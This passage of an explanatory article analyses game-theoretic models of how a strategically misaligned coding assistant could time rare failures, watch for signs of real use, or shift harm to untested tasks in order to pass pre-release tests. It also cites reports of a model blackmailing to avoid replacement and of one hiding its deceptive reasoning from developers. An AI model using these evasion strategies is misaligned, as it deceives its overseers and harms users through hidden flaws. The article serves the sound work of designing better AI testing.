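| −1% | 1.1% | 0.002% | 109 |
| −0.1% | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0.1% or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

An assistant that dislikes honest work even slightly will almost certainly fail a test. It would rather stay unreleased than behave well 99.9% of the time, so it risks misbehaving more often. An assistant that slightly likes honest work never misbehaves. The 37% figure therefore applies only to a system that is almost exactly indifferent to honest work, and is not a general chance of getting past a test.

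Chen and colleagues mostly study systems that dislike behaving well, and they prove that enough tests will catch nearly all of these. But a developer can sometimes do better by releasing them. Suppose a misaligned system gains 9 from each bad act and loses 1 from each good one, so it is willing to behave well up to 90% of the time. Suppose also that the developer gains 1 from each good act and loses 1 from each bad one. The developer could promise to release any system that behaves well in at least a set share of a very long series of tests, with that share slightly under 90%. Misaligned systems would then behave well just often enough to pass, and nearly all would be released. If half of all systems are misaligned, the developer gains an average of nearly 0.9 per use, compared with 0.5 if it rejected every misaligned one. Rejecting misaligned systems is the better aim when one bad act can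 do far more harm than a good one does good, as with security holes.

This plan works only if the developer keeps its promise. With these numbers, a system that behaves well 80% of the time is still worth releasing, so the developer would be tempted to accept it after the tests. A system that expected this would behave worse. Without a binding promise, the developer's best possible average falls back to 0.5.

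Resetting the memory also matters. If the system remembers earlier runs, the developer can still create uncertainty by picking the number of tests at random, say between 0 and 1,000. A misaligned system does best by misbehaving on its first run, so the developer catches it unless the number is zero, which has a probability of one in 1,001. In that case, the developer has to release a system it has never tested. Chen and colleagues prove that if the developer would back out of releasing an untested system, and the number of tests has a limit, testing a system with perfect memory is useless. Such a system can identify any run beyond the limit as real, and the argument works backwards from there.

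### Signs that a run is real

Tests rarely match real use perfectly. Suppose a share u of real uses contains a sign that never appears in a test. The assistant can safely insert a hole whenever it sees the sign, and then has to choose a failure rate, r, for all other runs. Its expected gain per use is

(1 − r)^N × [u + (1 − u)r].

With 1,000 tests, the results are as follows.

| Real uses with a sign | Chance of passing | Failures in 10,000 uses |
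|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 10 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 |

As u rises from zero to 1/1,001, the assistant moves its failures from ordinary runs to runs with the sign. Its overall failure rate in use does not change, but it becomes harder to catch. Once u is at least 1/(N + 1), the assistant behaves perfectly whenever it sees no sign, and a tester learns nothing from the tests about whether it is misaligned. Adding tests cannot help, because this only lowers the threshold.

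Signs that appear only in tests are less damaging. If 99% of the tests are recognisable and real uses never are, the assistant behaves well in the recognisable tests and fails in about 10% of all other runs. It still passes 37% of the time and then causes about 1,000 failures. The 1,000 tests are about as useful as ten realistic ones, and adding realistic tests does reduce the harm.

The two cases suggest a remedy that doesn't require perfectly realistic tests. Chen and colleagues prove that a developer can still catch nearly all systems that dislike behaving well, as long as every sign that occurs in real use also appears in tests at some minimum rate. A sign can be much rarer in tests than in real use, provided the developer runs enough tests. A developer should therefore copy the signs of real use into some tests. Some signs, such as news that breaks after the release, can't be copied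 in advance.

A strategic system can also exploit differences between tasks. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to several testing scenarios and shows that a system may behave well in one so that it can misbehave in another. Suppose customers use the assistant equally for websites and for payment systems, and a hole in a payment system is worth ten times as much to the assistant as a hole in a website. If the company runs 900 website tests and 100 payment tests, the assistant will never fail on a website, so the website tests have no effect. It will fail on one payment task in 101, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. If it passes, it will leave about 50 holes in payment systems. Splitting the tests evenly would reduce that to about ten.

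### Predicting an action or only its probability

If a system draws a fresh random number on each run, more tests can at best reveal its exact probability of failure, not whether the next run will fail. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies how much this difference matters. In the paper, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice on his behalf, and Alice can pay to analyse the robot first. She learns exactly what the robot will do from one kind of analysis, but only the probability of each action from the other.

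Suppose the robot plays rock-paper-scissors by using its own random number generator to pick each move with probability one third. Alice wins every game if she learns the exact move, but gains nothing if she learns only the probabilities. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, then knowing the chosen robot's probabilities is enough to give Alice the move. The two arrangements look the same to someone who plays once, as systems A and B did in the first section.

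The difference can decide whether people cooperate. In the paper's trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000, which will earn a $40,000 profit. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob get $20,000 each. If it defects, it keeps her $100,000. Without any analysis of the robot, Bob does best by sending one that defects, so Alice refuses and both get nothing.

Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's exact action. She won't always pay, because Bob would then always send an honest robot and she could save the money by skipping the analysis. In the resulting equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), she analyses the robot 80% of the time and otherwise lends without checking, and the robot defects 2% of the time. Alice makes $17,600 on average and Bob makes $20,000, so both are better off than if the analysis were unavailable.

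If Alice can learn only the probabilities, this cooperation breaks down. Bob can replace an honest robot with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still lend to it. He can keep lowering that rate to 100/120, or 83.3%, where her expected profit from lending is zero. At that point the analysis costs her $2,000 and can earn her nothing, so she stops paying for it. Bob then has no reason to send anything but a thief, so Alice refuses to lend. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the robot sees the other player's move before acting, learning only the probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides.

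Giving Alice a middle option can help. Suppose she can also make a safer deal, which pays each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. Bob now has a reason not to let the cooperation rate fall below 75/85, or 88.2%, because Alice would then switch to the safer deal, which is worth less to him. At 88.2%, she makes enough to cover the cost of the analysis. In equilibrium, about 8% of Bob's robots are outright thieves, Alice makes about $3,400 on average, and Bob makes about $17,200.

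A developer in Alice's position might measure a system's failure probability perfectly and release it whenever the expected benefit exceeded the expected harm. A strategic system would then misbehave as often as it could while still being released, leaving the developer with almost no net benefit. To block each failure in advance, the developer would have to predict exactly what the system would do, which requires controlling its random draws and its full context. But if Alice could predict everything, she could also guess the password to the account where Bob keeps his profits, so he might refuse to deal with her at all.

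### Honest mistakes and unrecognised harm

The coding-assistant model assumes that an aligned assistant never makes a mistake. If an aligned assistant accidentally leaves a hole in one run out of 1,000, it will pass 1,000 tests only 37% of the time, exactly as often as the misaligned one. The company could allow one failed test, which would let the aligned assistant pass 74% of the time. But the misaligned assistant would then raise its rate to about 0.16%, pass 52% of the time and cause about 16 failures instead of ten.

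The assumption that testers recognise every harmful act matters more. In the 2025 paper, Kovařík and colleagues add a harmful action that the company can't tell from honest work, though it serves the misaligned assistant's goal less well than an obvious hole. A misaligned assistant that can take this action will never do honest work. The value of the hidden harm takes the place of c in the earlier formula, so if it is at least a thousandth of the value of an obvious hole, the assistant does best to avoid obvious holes altogether. If it is a hundredth, the assistant passes every test and then does hidden harm in all 10,000 uses. That is worth as much to it as 100 obvious holes, compared with the ten it could expect after passing in the original model. More tests would only give it more reason to choose hidden harm.

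The model also leaves out what happens after release, so its result is too pessimistic in one respect. If the company monitored real use and withdrew the assistant at the first hole, the assistant's best rate would fall to about one in 4,200. It would pass the tests 79% of the time but could never leave more than one hole. This again depends on someone recognising the hole. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an economics paper on delegating decisions to an AI that may be misaligned, instead restricts the AI's information and freedom of action so that it can do only limited harm even if nobody detects it.

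The assistant's goals must also be stable and extend beyond a single run. A copy that cared only about its own run would lose nothing by misbehaving in a test, so it would always misbehave and be caught in the first one. To hold back, a copy has to value what other copies will do after the release. It must also stick to the plan that looks best in advance. Players with imperfect recall can be tempted to depart from such a plan when they act, and Chen and colleagues assume that the AI resists this temptation.

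### Whether current systems can do this

A system needs some way to randomise if it is to misbehave once in 1,001 runs without remembering the others. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this skill in six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Each had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. When the probabilities were unequal and the models could reason first, they nearly always gave the more likely letter. Luna gave the less likely letter in 6 of 960 answers, and Haiku never did. Following the stated probabilities exactly would have produced about 166 such answers from each.

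Showing the models their previous choices did not fix this. Some began to alternate or fill quotas, such as exactly five of each letter in every ten. When given a tool that returned random numbers, all six came within three percentage points of the stated probabilities on average. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*, a 2026 paper, reports that frontier models can hold an action to a low rate in some conditions, but most are unreliable below about 1% without help.

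These results are only partly reassuring. Coding agents can usually run programs, so they can generate random numbers. A tester who reads the logs might notice an agent doing this for no apparent reason. But an agent could also use some detail of the prompt, such as its length, to decide when to misbehave. It would then resemble system B, and repeating the same prompts would not expose it.

Choosing a good rate is a separate skill from keeping to that rate. Foster also had the models play a game in which the best strategy is to randomise. In all 16 Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model worked out the right probabilities but then argued for a single action. The models had no stake in the game and nobody had told them to randomise, so this is weak evidence about what a model would do when pursuing a goal.

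Kovařík and colleagues argue that some research on such scenarios should start early, though others would wait for more evidence that AI systems scheme. They concede that, as far as they knew in 2025, AI systems had deceived people on their own initiative only in simulated settings. But they point out that nobody might notice scheming when it began, and that solutions could take years to develop. The model supports the first point, because an assistant that waits for a reliable sign of real use produces no evidence of scheming in tests that lack one, however many are run. A clean record therefore can't show that the fear is mistaken, and settling the question requires other evidence, such as tests that contain convincing signs of real use.

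The evidence they cite from real models doesn't show anything like a chosen failure rate. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 84% of runs when it believed that another model would replace it. A system trying to pass its tests would have resorted to blackmail far less often. A closer parallel is the OpenAI model they describe, which developers penalised for deceptive reasoning and which eventually learned to hide the signs of that reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

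The second example doesn't require a deliberate plan, only a process that removes whatever people can detect. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to weeds that evolved to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. A developer who keeps retraining or discarding models until one passes the tests could similarly end up with a model that fails too rarely for the tests to catch, or only in situations they don't cover.
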